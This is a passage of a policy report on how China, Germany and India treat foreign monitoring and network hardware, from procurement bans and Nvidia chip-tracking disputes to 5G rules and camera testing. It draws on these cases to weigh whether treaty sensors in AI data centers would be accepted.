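Many of the objections to Kaspersky would not apply to a sensor that had no update channel and no outside connection. Its maker could not send it malware, change what it searched for or log in from abroad, and would have no protective updates to withhold. The sensor also could not send the maker a running list of the host's equipment and its weaknesses. The maker would still be subject to a rival's laws and could build in a flaw or a timed shutdown before delivery, so the host would have to examine the design and the finished units. A network tap would still hold sensitive data, and its readings would have to leave the building for the inspecting side to use them, perhaps on a storage device that the host had checked first. A fixed device would also keep any accidental defects, and the host might have to replace every unit to correct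 one. These problems are smaller than the ones Kaspersky posed, but a host that insisted on a completely effective safeguard would still refuse the sensor.

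## China's replacement of foreign hardware and software

For roughly a decade, China has been replacing American technology with its own. Chinese officials more often tell state buyers to pick from a list of approved products, whereas Western governments have mostly excluded suppliers they distrust and let buyers choose among the rest. China calls its program Xinchuang (loosely, "IT innovation"). It has published some of the program's rules and kept others secret, including the one that matters most for AI data centers.

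### Approved products and the Micron decision

In December 2023, China's finance and industry ministries published purchasing standards for government computers and software. *关于印发《操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023年版）》的通知* (China's Ministry of Finance, 2023), which covers operating systems, requires Party and government offices down to the township level, and the public institutions that support them, to buy systems that have passed a state assessment of whether they are "secure and reliable". Other buyers may omit this requirement. In a parallel notice, China's Ministry of Finance (2023) set the same condition for the processors and operating systems in general-purpose servers.

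To have a product assessed, suppliers apply to a testing center that belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. On December 26, 2023, the center listed 18 processors, six operating systems and 11 databases that had passed. Chinese companies had developed all of them, according to Asia Times. The list included no Intel or AMD processors, although the two companies make most of the processors in personal computers (Fortune 2024).

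The standards do not name or bar any foreign company. A supplier has to submit its design documents and code, and approval lasts three years. Asia Times inferred that Intel and AMD might qualify if they handed over this information. They are unlikely to try, because they would be giving a foreign intelligence service the designs of some of the world's most widely used chips. The makers of a treaty sensor would risk less by sharing its design, since both sides would probably see it anyway. An approved product also does not have to be Chinese in origin. The list includes a processor from Hygon, whose chips were developed from a design that AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture.

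The operating system standard also indicates which safeguards Chinese officials want. The supplier must be able to provide its source code for third-party review, and the code must contain no backdoors. The system may collect only data that the user has authorized. The supplier must store that data in mainland China, and the servers that deliver patches and other downloads must be there too. Kaspersky offered the United States similar measures, but the Commerce Department rejected them.

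The ministries require buyers to accept a bidder's signed letter promising to meet the standard, and forbid them to ask for test reports before delivery. Most of the scrutiny therefore has to come from the state assessment.

If officials applied the same conditions to a treaty sensor, a device with open code and no update channel could meet most of them. The requirement to keep data in China would be harder to meet, because the inspecting side needs the readings. Its inspectors might have to study the readings in China and take home only a short result.

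In May 2023, China's Cybersecurity Review Office, part of the country's internet regulator, also publicly barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. The office said it had found serious security problems but did not describe them. A memory chip has no network connection of its own, so it is poorly suited to spying, though a faulty one could corrupt data or crash a server. Buyers could still get foreign memory from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea. The decision came seven months after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and may have been partly retaliation.

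Micron announced a $603 million investment in its Chinese packaging plant the following month, but in 2025 it decided to stop selling server chips in China. Its experience shows that even a simple, unconnected sensor may not be safe from exclusion, because simplicity does not help if the host never explains its objection.

### Document 79 and the order against security software

*China Intensifies Push to 'Delete America' From Its Technology* (Lin, 2024), a Wall Street Journal article, revealed the contents of a secret order usually called Document 79. In September 2022 SASAC, the agency that supervises China's state-owned companies, ordered those in finance, energy and other sectors to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027 and to report their progress every quarter. Officials showed the order to senior executives but did not let them make copies.

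In April 2023, SASAC posted online a document with the same number and month as the secret order. The *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises* (2022) urges state companies to become more efficient and innovative, but it never mentions removing foreign software. Executives may have seen a fuller version, or the secret order may be a separate document. The 2027 deadline therefore rests on the Journal's unnamed sources.

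The general shift to Chinese products is better documented. In 2018, the customs office in the city of Ningbo preferred servers from American brands such as Dell, with Intel processors. Five years later it asked for Chinese servers with Huawei chips. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American server maker, got about 14 percent of its revenue from China in 2018 and 4 percent in 2023. But some state companies were slow to replace foreign products that their core business depended on, because they doubted that the Chinese versions were stable enough.

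The order against foreign security software went beyond state companies. Reuters reported in *Beijing tells firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software, sources say* (2026) that in January 2026 the authorities told Chinese companies to stop using products from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. Reuters relied on three people briefed on the matter and could not establish how many companies received the notice. Lee (2026), in *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms*, had firmer evidence because Bloomberg had seen the directive. Companies had to find any listed products they used and replace them with Chinese ones by mid-2026.

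The authorities' reasons were much like the American case against Kaspersky. They feared that the software could send confidential data abroad, and they accused its makers of ties to intelligence agencies but gave no evidence of them. In a notice dated December 19, 2025, a securities regulator said only that "recent work" had found security issues in Palo Alto's products.

Trade protection explains at most part of the list. CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and several others told reporters that they did not sell in China, so banning them would bring little business to Chinese competitors such as 360 Security Technology. Some of the firms had angered Beijing by accusing Chinese hackers of attacks, and Check Point had published such a report a month earlier. Even so, China's fear of foreign security software is as plausible as the fear of Kaspersky's software was.

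### The rule for state-funded data centers

In the fall of 2025 Chinese regulators turned to AI chips. The main account, Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), came from two people familiar with the guidance. They described three requirements:

- New data center projects that have received any state money may use only Chinese AI chips.
- Projects less than 30 percent complete must remove any foreign chips they have installed and cancel plans to buy more.
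- Regulators will decide case by case what more advanced projects may keep.

The guidance covered Nvidia's H20, then the best AI chip the company could legally sell to China. It also covered the more powerful H200 and B200, which American rules barred but Chinese buyers could get on the gray market. The sources did not identify the agencies that had issued the guidance or know whether it applied nationwide. *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, calls the guidance legislation, but nothing in Reuters' account suggests that it went through a legislature. FDD also notes that the guidance set no rule for data centers already in operation.

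The guidance could apply very widely because of the words "any state money". Reuters found in government tenders that AI data center projects had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and most Chinese data centers have had some state help with construction. One of the first projects to stop belonged to a private company that had accepted state funds. The company had planned to install Nvidia chips at a site in the northwest, but suspended the project before breaking ground.

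The 30 percent threshold suggests that regulators saw no emergency. If they had believed that Nvidia's chips were already leaking secrets, they would have had good reason to start with the data centers in use. Instead, they started where replacement cost least. A developer can redesign a half-empty building around Huawei chips fairly cheaply, but replacing the chips in a working data center means new hardware, rewritten software and months of lost computing. The threshold does not prove that regulators had no security fears, since Britain also left Huawei equipment in place for years to avoid disruption.

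### What China has allowed since

China had already shown off a data center that ran entirely on Chinese AI chips, and it now plans to build many more with few foreign parts. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft plan reported by Bloomberg. China would spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centers, run mostly by the state companies China Mobile and China Telecom. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, including AI chips. The draft is looser than the 2025 guidance in that it would let foreign suppliers provide up to a fifth of that technology.

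Officials also made an exception for the leading AI companies. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, but for months the Chinese authorities let almost none in. In July 2026, the authorities told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might stay below 200,000, while a single large data center can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

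By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the first shipments, a tenth of what the United States had cleared each to buy, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers grow, and regulators said they could send chips to Hong Kong. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, thought the exception had come too late for Nvidia to recover the market.

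Nvidia's chips were still common, however. The company said in August that it was effectively shut out of China's data center market, but the research firm IDC estimated that it accounted for 34 percent of AI chip shipments there in the first half of 2026. A Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), helps explain the difference. Reporters examined more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found projects worth over $3 billion that were designed to use restricted Nvidia chips. That sum includes buildings and power systems, and some of the projects exist only on paper. The buyers included universities and ventures backed by local governments. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported that the national supercomputing center in Jinan was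 also still obtaining Nvidia products.

A ban tied to state money should cover these buyers. Some may have started early enough to qualify for case-by-case review, or the guidance may apply only in certain provinces. Others may be ignoring it. Whatever the reason, a Chinese rule against foreign hardware in data centers evidently has exceptions in practice when the domestic alternative is scarce or worse.

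Because China's rules are secret, its officials can easily make exceptions to them. An American president would have to ask Congress to change a statute to allow Huawei's chips in a treaty sensor, but Chinese officials can tell three companies that an exception exists, and they could admit treaty sensors just as quietly. China could withdraw that permission as easily as the United States could withdraw a waiver, so the inspecting side would want China to publish it or write it into the agreement.

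### Three motives and what each predicts

According to reports, China adopted these measures because it fears espionage through foreign technology, fears that the United States will cut off its supplies, and wants its own companies to grow. All three reasons lead to the same purchasing rule, but they would lead to different decisions about whether to accept a treaty sensor.

#### Fear of espionage

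According to Lin, Xi Jinping resolved to replace foreign technology partly because Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, revealed in 2013 that American agencies had hacked Chinese phone networks, universities and companies. The same fear of foreign spying appears in the order against security software. Beijing has also cited cybersecurity as a reason for holding back Nvidia's H200 chip, and regulators summoned the company in 2025 over alleged tracking functions in its chips.

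If this is the main motive, China would resist anything that could carry data out of the building. It would object most to a network tap that reported to the United States, whose surveillance Snowden exposed. Chinese officials might accept a power meter after a full inspection, and they would probably want Chinese factories to build it. Local assembly would not satisfy them, though, if Americans had designed the electronics and kept part of the design secret.

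#### Fear of being cut off

SASAC issued Document 79 while Washington was tightening its chip export rules, and Chinese companies have had more reason to worry since then. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted their use of Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, which many had rented to get around the earlier controls. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is now considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers, according to the Reuters story *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. Tencent's president said the American rule "sets everyone back in China," and Chinese factories cannot yet meet the demand for chips.

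A government that fears losing a foreign supplier's cooperation would have little reason to object to a power meter, because the chips keep running if the meter fails. But China would have a strong reason to refuse a processor that could disconnect or disable AI chips, because it would give Washington a more direct form of the control that China is trying to escape. Even a meter could create some dependence if the agreement required working sensors and only the United States could supply them, so China would want a stock of spares or the right to make its own.

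This motive could also make an agreement more attractive to China if the United States offered to relax its export controls in return for verification. The H200 episode shows that such an offer would have limited appeal, because China let its companies import only a small share of the chips Washington had cleared. It apparently does not want to rely on Nvidia again, even when it can. A binding promise of supply might be worth more to Beijing than a license that the next administration could cancel, but probably less than American negotiators would expect.

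#### Industrial policy

China's state sector spent more than 48 trillion yuan (about $6.6 trillion) in 2022, and directing even a small part of that to Chinese products gives their makers income and experience. Lin quotes Han Lin, a business adviser, who pointed out that software improves through constant feedback from users. The same is true of AI chips. Chinese developers prefer Nvidia partly because its software is reliable, and Huawei cannot catch up easily unless more developers use its products.

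If industrial policy were the whole explanation, China would have no strong objection to foreign sensors, because they would not compete with these products. It might ask for a share of the manufacturing, since an order for millions of devices would be valuable. Unlike in the first case, it might accept local assembly of an American design.

#### Which motive matters most

For AI chips, the evidence favors industrial policy and fear of being cut off as China's motives. Beijing's instruction to keep most H200s outside the mainland is especially strong evidence. A Chinese company that trains a model on those chips in Hong Kong or Southeast Asia still exposes its work to the same hardware, often in a building that foreigners control. The instruction would therefore do little to protect the model from an American backdoor, but it does leave the domestic market to Huawei and its Chinese competitors.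 It might also protect mainland computing from sabotage, though no one in these reports gave that reason.

Concern about espionage better explains the order against security software, and a treaty sensor has more in common with that software than with an AI chip. Both would observe a company's systems, and the sensor would openly report to a rival. The Chinese government seems willing to accept American chips when it needs them, but it has shown much less tolerance for American products that monitor systems. The security software order is therefore probably a better guide to China's likely answer on sensors than the data center guidance, even though the guidance covers the buildings where sensors would go.

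### State and private data centers

The 2025 guidance covers any new project with state money, which could include most new data centers in China, and state companies would control most of the planned national network. A data center that ByteDance or Alibaba built entirely with its own money would fall outside the guidance, and so might many older sites. Foreign sensors would in principle be easier to install in these private facilities, because their owners are used to American hardware and might welcome the sensors in return for more chips. But the owners would not decide alone, since officials already control how many H200s these companies may import, and the security software order applied to private companies too. Private data centers also host much of China's most advanced AI work, so they hold the secrets that Beijing would most want to protect. They might be a sensible place for a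 voluntary trial of power meters, but a trial of network taps would need government approval, just as it would in a state-owned building.

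## China's objection to location tracking in Nvidia chips

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip could be tracked or switched off from abroad. This is the closest any government has come to refusing a sensor required by a treaty, because China was objecting to a foreign monitoring function in AI hardware. But the United States had only proposed the function, and planned to impose it without asking China, whereas a treaty would need China's consent.

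### The Chip Security Act

American export rules bar the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, but smugglers buy them through other countries. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on December 3, 2026, that he believed this was happening. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect such smuggling. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the bill's original text, which gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Chips sold legally to China might therefore have to include it too.

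In the bill's second stage, the Commerce Department would spend a year studying further security mechanisms and could then require chip companies to add them within two years, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. A Chinese official reading the bill in mid-2025 could not have known what other mechanisms American chips might eventually have to contain.

Congress has since loosened the requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives Commerce a year and lets the department choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical checks, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Commerce could so enforce the law without putting anything in the chip, though American auditors might then need to enter foreign data centers.

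The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, argues that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It does not stop a company from adding one or a later Congress from requiring one.

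The bill is not yet law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense act. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, and Congress has passed a defense act every year for more than half a century. One of the other bills would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months, so China would get fewer chips as well as stricter tracking.

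### How a chip would show where it is

The main technical option for locating a chip is to time its replies, which can't travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a smuggler moved a chip from Singapore to Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometers away, the round trip from a server in Singapore would take at least 25 milliseconds, while a chip still in Singapore could reply in one or two. The smuggler could make the chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but not closer.

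*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites research estimating that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could sign replies to these servers. But a server locates whatever holds the secret key, so a smuggler who extracted the key could answer from a machine in Singapore. Ansari expects software versions soon but thinks that hardware versions with strong protection against tampering still need research.

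The method is also accurate only to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify a country but not a building. If the nearest server were in Seoul, about 950 kilometers from Beijing, the check would reveal very little about a chip that China had bought legally.

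A location check therefore reveals much less than a network tap or even a power meter. But the chip has to keep responding to a foreign server, and the check can also form part of a kill switch. Ansari describes a proposal called region locking, in which a chip stops working if it cannot prove that it is in a permitted location.

### The summons

The regulator's notice covered both tracking and remote shutdown. According to a translation by GMTEight, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and a statement by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies were "mature". The regulator invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and submit evidence.

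Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that the notice asserted the H20 had a backdoor vulnerability because it contained these technologies. The translated text is more careful, saying that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had come to light but describing no test of the H20 and no specific flaw. The bill in Congress showed only what future chips might have to do.

State media soon took up the complaint. Xinhua's report, which ran as China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), closely followed the notice. The next day a commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded convincing proof that the chips were safe. On August 10 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, argued that the H20 was not safe, advanced or energy-efficient, and that buyers could choose something else.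 Fear of a backdoor would not explain the criticism of the chip's performance, so the post seems to have been partly meant to promote Chinese chips.

### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia responded within a day that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). On August 5 it published a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", which was aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. Nvidia argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers, and that it differed from a phone's lost-device finder because the owner controls the finder and can turn it off.

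Some Americans had made a similar argument against the bill. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that location checks could make American and allied systems less secure. Chip companies have a commercial interest in avoiding new requirements, but the technical concern is reasonable because attackers can try to exploit any function that accepts outside commands or queries.

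China could not verify the denial. The H100, a close relative of the H20, has 80 billion transistors, and nobody outside Nvidia could examine them all for a hidden function. Nvidia, like Intel and AMD, was also unlikely to give its designs to Chinese inspectors.

### What Chinese companies could buy afterwards

After the summons, Chinese officials put pressure on buyers. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. The guidance that reserved state-funded data centers for domestic chips came that fall.

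China relaxed its policy in January 2026, when it cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, according to a Washington Examiner photo caption that cites Reuters. The chips were slow to arrive. The H20 and H200 belong to the same generation of Nvidia designs, so if one had a hidden shutdown function, the other probably did too.

Sri (2026), in *Nvidia’s China Shipments Hit New Hurdle As US Imposes Security Review*, reported that H200s bound for China would first pass through the United States for a national security screening, partly so that the US government could collect a 25 percent share of the revenue. This gave the United States a clear opportunity to tamper with the chips, yet Beijing later let thousands of H200s in. It either did not believe that the chips contained a kill switch or thought that a limited number were worth the risk.

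### From optional software to a condition of business

In December 2025 Nvidia began offering customers software that showed which country their chips were in. Wccftech described it as an opt-in tool that let operators monitor the condition and location of all their AI chips. Nvidia said the software could not shut a chip down, which fitted the company's distinction between a backdoor and a tool that the owner controls.

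It also suggested that the Chinese regulator had been right about the tracking technology, if not about shutdown. Nvidia had demonstrated the software privately before the release, but was slower to confirm this to American lawmakers. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster later said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

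On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the previously optional software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" outside the United States, but gave no start date. Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI chips. Customers use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, and it covers more than 100,000 chips. It estimates location partly from how long messages take to arrive, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

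Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that Nvidia had previously opposed tighter controls. The announcement came a day before Huang faced questions in Congress, and Nvidia made the change before any law required it. In about a year, a tool that customers could decline became a condition of business because the US government had enough influence over Nvidia. This supports China's position better than anything in the 2025 notice, because a host that agreed to a harmless function in a foreign chip would have to expect the terms to change.

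### Was the summons a bargaining move?

The timing suggests that China's objection was at least partly a bargaining move. The United States had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier, and American and Chinese trade negotiators had met in Stockholm only days before (Chen, *For Nvidia*). By casting doubt on the chip, Beijing could show that it did not see renewed sales as much of a concession. The objection's lack of technical detail and China's later decision to admit the H200 both fit this explanation.

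Other evidence suggests the concern was genuine. Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips, and discouraging them from buying the H20 slowed their AI work. A regulator that only wanted leverage could have dropped the issue once the talks moved on, but the pressure on buyers continued into the fall. The Chip Security Act also gave China a good reason to object early, while the companies that would have to build location tracking were still opposing it.

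Beijing's fear was probably real, but Beijing also saw a use for it. The exception it made for the H200 suggests that it will set the fear aside to get something it values. It might have accepted tracking as well in exchange for something it wanted, though nobody has made such an offer.

### Imposed tracking and agreed monitoring

The American plan would have helped enforce export controls that China opposes, and it would have given China nothing in return, since no Chinese device would have checked chips in the United States. Under an agreement, China would also receive readings from American data centers and help decide what the devices measure. This would remove much of the political offense of the 2025 dispute, because China's government could present the sensors to its public as an exchange between equals.

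Reciprocity would also discourage abuse. If the United States used its sensors to spy, China could remove them and stop supplying readings, and it might spy on American facilities in return. But this protects a host only against abuse that it can detect. A hidden function would work whether or not China had consented to the device, so China would still demand evidence that the hardware contained no hidden functions. That evidence could be easier to provide for a simple, separate sensor than for the H20, but because of the sensor's design rather than the reciprocal agreement.

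Placing the device outside the chip would do more to address the fear of remote shutdown, as long as the device could only measure. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and found kill switches in four of them. China would object to these as it did to the supposed kill switch in the H20, and Ansari expects many states to find remote disabling unacceptable if one party holds the authority. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown might help, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

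Location would also remain an issue. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of where chips are, and inspectors would need exact sites, whereas the American checks could barely distinguish neighboring cities. Consent matters because a state that joins an agreement expects to declare its data centers. Inspectors can count the chips there without requiring them to connect to a foreign server. Military sites would be harder to handle, since their locations may be secret and a rival could use the registry to choose targets.

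China would also still distrust American law under an agreement. In 2025 it objected partly to what Congress might later order Nvidia to do, and Nvidia has since shown how readily a company can change its terms under pressure. The agreement would have to define a fixed set of functions for each device, and China would still want devices without an update channel in case the United States broke its promise.

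## Germany and India: foreign equipment admitted on conditions

Germany has let its phone companies keep most of their Huawei antennas, as long as another company's software controls them. India lets foreign companies sell internet-connected security cameras once an approved laboratory has tested them. Both governments worry about China, but they started by setting conditions on the equipment instead of banning it. Each has since moved closer to excluding Chinese companies.

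### The German contracts of 2024

In July 2024 the German government reached an agreement with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica, the country's three established mobile operators. According to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Greater security and technological sovereignty for the German 5G mobile network* (2024), the operators must stop using critical Huawei and ZTE components in their 5G core networks by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 they must also replace the critical functions of Huawei and ZTE management systems in the access network of masts and in the transport network, which carries traffic between the masts and the core. The agreement does not require them to remove the antennas.

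The first deadline is less than four weeks away, but the operators have had to do little to meet it. They had begun replacing Huawei equipment in their core networks years earlier, and ZTE had no presence in German networks, according to heise online's *5G networks*.

The contracts ended a formal review that could have led to a ban. The ministry had asked whether a foreign government controlled the manufacturers, whether they had taken part in activities that harmed the security of Germany or its allies, and whether using their components fitted German, EU and NATO security policy. As in Australia, better code would not have helped Huawei pass. Nancy Faeser, then interior minister, said that neither she nor her ministry had discussed the case with the company during the review. Britain, by contrast, spent a decade reading Huawei's code before capping the company's share of its networks and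 then banning it from 5G.

Faeser did not publish the results of the review. But according to heise online, people in government had been saying for some time that nobody had found a kill switch or any other preparation for sabotage or spying, and that they doubted Huawei's reliability in the medium term. Huawei complained that it had seen "no comprehensible evidence or plausible scenarios" showing that its products were a risk.

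### Why Germany focused on the management software

A base station serves the phones around it, but the management software configures and controls base stations across an operator's network. Anyone who could send commands through that software might be able to shut down base stations across the country at once. A government that fears sabotage can remove one of the easiest ways to cause a nationwide failure by changing who controls the software, without sending crews to tens of thousands of sites.

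Deutsche Telekom had suggested this approach itself. Its *Statement on the agreement with the German government regarding Chinese 5G components* explains that operators will replace the manufacturers' proprietary control software with a third party's. This is difficult because the parts of a mobile network communicate through many software interfaces that the manufacturers have never disclosed. The company admitted that nobody sold a suitable product and said it was developing one.

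The plan also required Huawei, the company Germany wanted to protect itself against, to open its interfaces. In July 2024 it was unclear whether Huawei would do so. Telekom hoped to depend less on any one manufacturer by adopting Open RAN, a set of common standards that lets operators combine radio equipment from different makers.

Even if the replacement works, Huawei will still write the code that runs inside each base station. The German condition therefore protects well against a remote command but much less well against something the maker built in, such as a timed shutdown.

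German law has also become weaker on updates in one respect. Operators once had to notify the interior ministry before using new critical components, and this sometimes covered software updates. The government told lawmakers in the Bundestag's *Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Verhinderung eines Datenabflusses über Telekommunikationskomponenten des Herstellers Huawei* (2026) that the current law contains no such duty. A separate telecommunications law lets operators use critical components only after a recognized body has certified them, but officials decide case by case whether this applies to an update. The government also refused to say, even in classified form, how many security incidents had involved Huawei equipment in German mobile networks.

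### What critics said about the contracts

Norbert Röttgen, a foreign policy specialist in the opposition CDU, called the agreement a retreat to suit the operators' interests. He argued that a 2021 security law had given the operators enough warning, so they had installed every Chinese 5G product since then at their own risk, and the government was now rewarding them for it. Konstantin von Notz, who chaired the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, belonged to the Greens, a governing party, but he thought five years was "simply an extremely long time".

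A shorter deadline would have been hard to meet without removing hardware, because the replacement software did not exist. Volker Wissing, then the digital minister, said the transition periods would allow an orderly change without endangering network expansion. But the critics' objection had merit, because the long deadline left Huawei's management software in control of German masts for up to five more years. The government seems to have judged that it had time to prepare for a future crisis with China.

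### Germany moves toward the antennas

By November 2026 the government was considering restricting the masts as well. dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026), which summarizes reports by the newspaper Handelsblatt and the news site Golem, describes a plan by the Federal Network Agency to classify every function of a 5G base station as critical. The interior ministry could then forbid operators from using particular manufacturers' components in base stations. The agency reasons that base stations perform central security and control functions and that a failure could spread beyond one region.

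This is close to what Australia concluded in 2018, and it casts doubt on the idea behind the 2024 contracts. If the base station itself performs critical functions, replacing the software above it leaves much of the risk in place. All the network operators called the plan disproportionate, and Deutsche Telekom warned that it would endanger service quality. The agency has not set a date for the final version, so for now the operators can keep their antennas.

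Under current law, the interior ministry can also prohibit critical components outside phone networks, in sectors that include energy, health and information technology. However, in March 2026 the government had not issued the regulation that would define which components are critical. It also did not fully know where Chinese parts were installed in the country's critical infrastructure, according to *Bundesregierung fehlt Lagebild zu chinesischen Bauteilen* (2026), a German news report from June. If the regulation listed monitoring devices, and the law counted a large AI data center as critical, the ministry could prohibit a treaty sensor there.

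### The EU's proposed rules on high-risk suppliers

A proposed EU law could replace parts of Germany's compromise. On January 20, 2026, the European Commission proposed a new version of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. It would make mobile operators remove high-risk suppliers' components from the "key assets" of their 5G networks, according to the regulatory research firm Cullen International (2026). The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that operators would have at most 36 months to do this after the Commission published its list of suppliers. The most serious violations could bring fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026). Whether Germany could keep its Huawei antennas would depend on which suppliers and assets the final law covered.

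Governments and lawmakers still disagree about details such as the deadline, which the European Parliament's version would cut to two years and Spain wanted to extend to four (El Español, *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo para que las*, 2026). Deutsche Telekom has urged Berlin to resist the law altogether (Seyfferth, *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act*, 2026). China's trade promotion agency argues that the proposal goes further than security requires and conflicts with world trade rules (Global Times, *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial bills violate WTO rules*, 2026).

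The Commission had also wanted the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, which would have made it easier to exclude any supplier with ties to them. Member states dropped this in late November because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing, according to Politico's reporting (summarized in Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, 2026). Regulators could still ban individual companies' equipment, so Huawei remains exposed (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). A Chinese company that nobody had listed would be in a better position, and so would a treaty sensor it built.

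The proposal is milder outside telecommunications. The Commission could order safeguards such as limits on sending data abroad, technical protections that an outside auditor checks, and staff vetting by national authorities. EU cybersecurity law already covers companies that run data centers, so these rules would probably apply to an AI data center. Several of the safeguards resemble those Kaspersky offered the United States, which did not accept them.

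Under the proposal, though, a high-risk supplier could not enter the market by passing tests. It would bar certification bodies from approving any of the supplier's products, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

### India's camera tests

India, by contrast, made security testing a condition of sale. In 2021 a minister told parliament that government institutions had about a million cameras from Chinese companies and that video data could end up on servers abroad. In June 2024 India began requiring security tests for cameras bought by the government. It extended the requirement on April 9, 2025, to all internet-connected surveillance cameras made in India or imported from then on. The rules do not name any country, but a senior official told Reuters that China was "part of the concern" and that the exploding pagers used against Hezbollah in 2024 had added to the urgency.

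A directorate of the IT ministry oversees the laboratories. Its requirements cover the camera's hardware and software and how the maker develops and sources them. Testers check that nobody can break in through the camera's debugging ports and that it starts only if its software has a valid digital signature. The camera must also encrypt its communications and have a casing that resists tampering. Makers must run analysis tools on their source code and submit the reports. A laboratory can ask for the code itself if the camera communicates through a proprietary protocol instead of a standard one such as Wi-Fi. Officials can also inspect factories abroad.

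A signature stops outsiders from loading altered software, but the maker holds the signing key and can still do so. India addresses this by retesting cameras after changes to their built-in software, which creates the same endless work that British engineers faced with Huawei's patches.

#### Objections and delays

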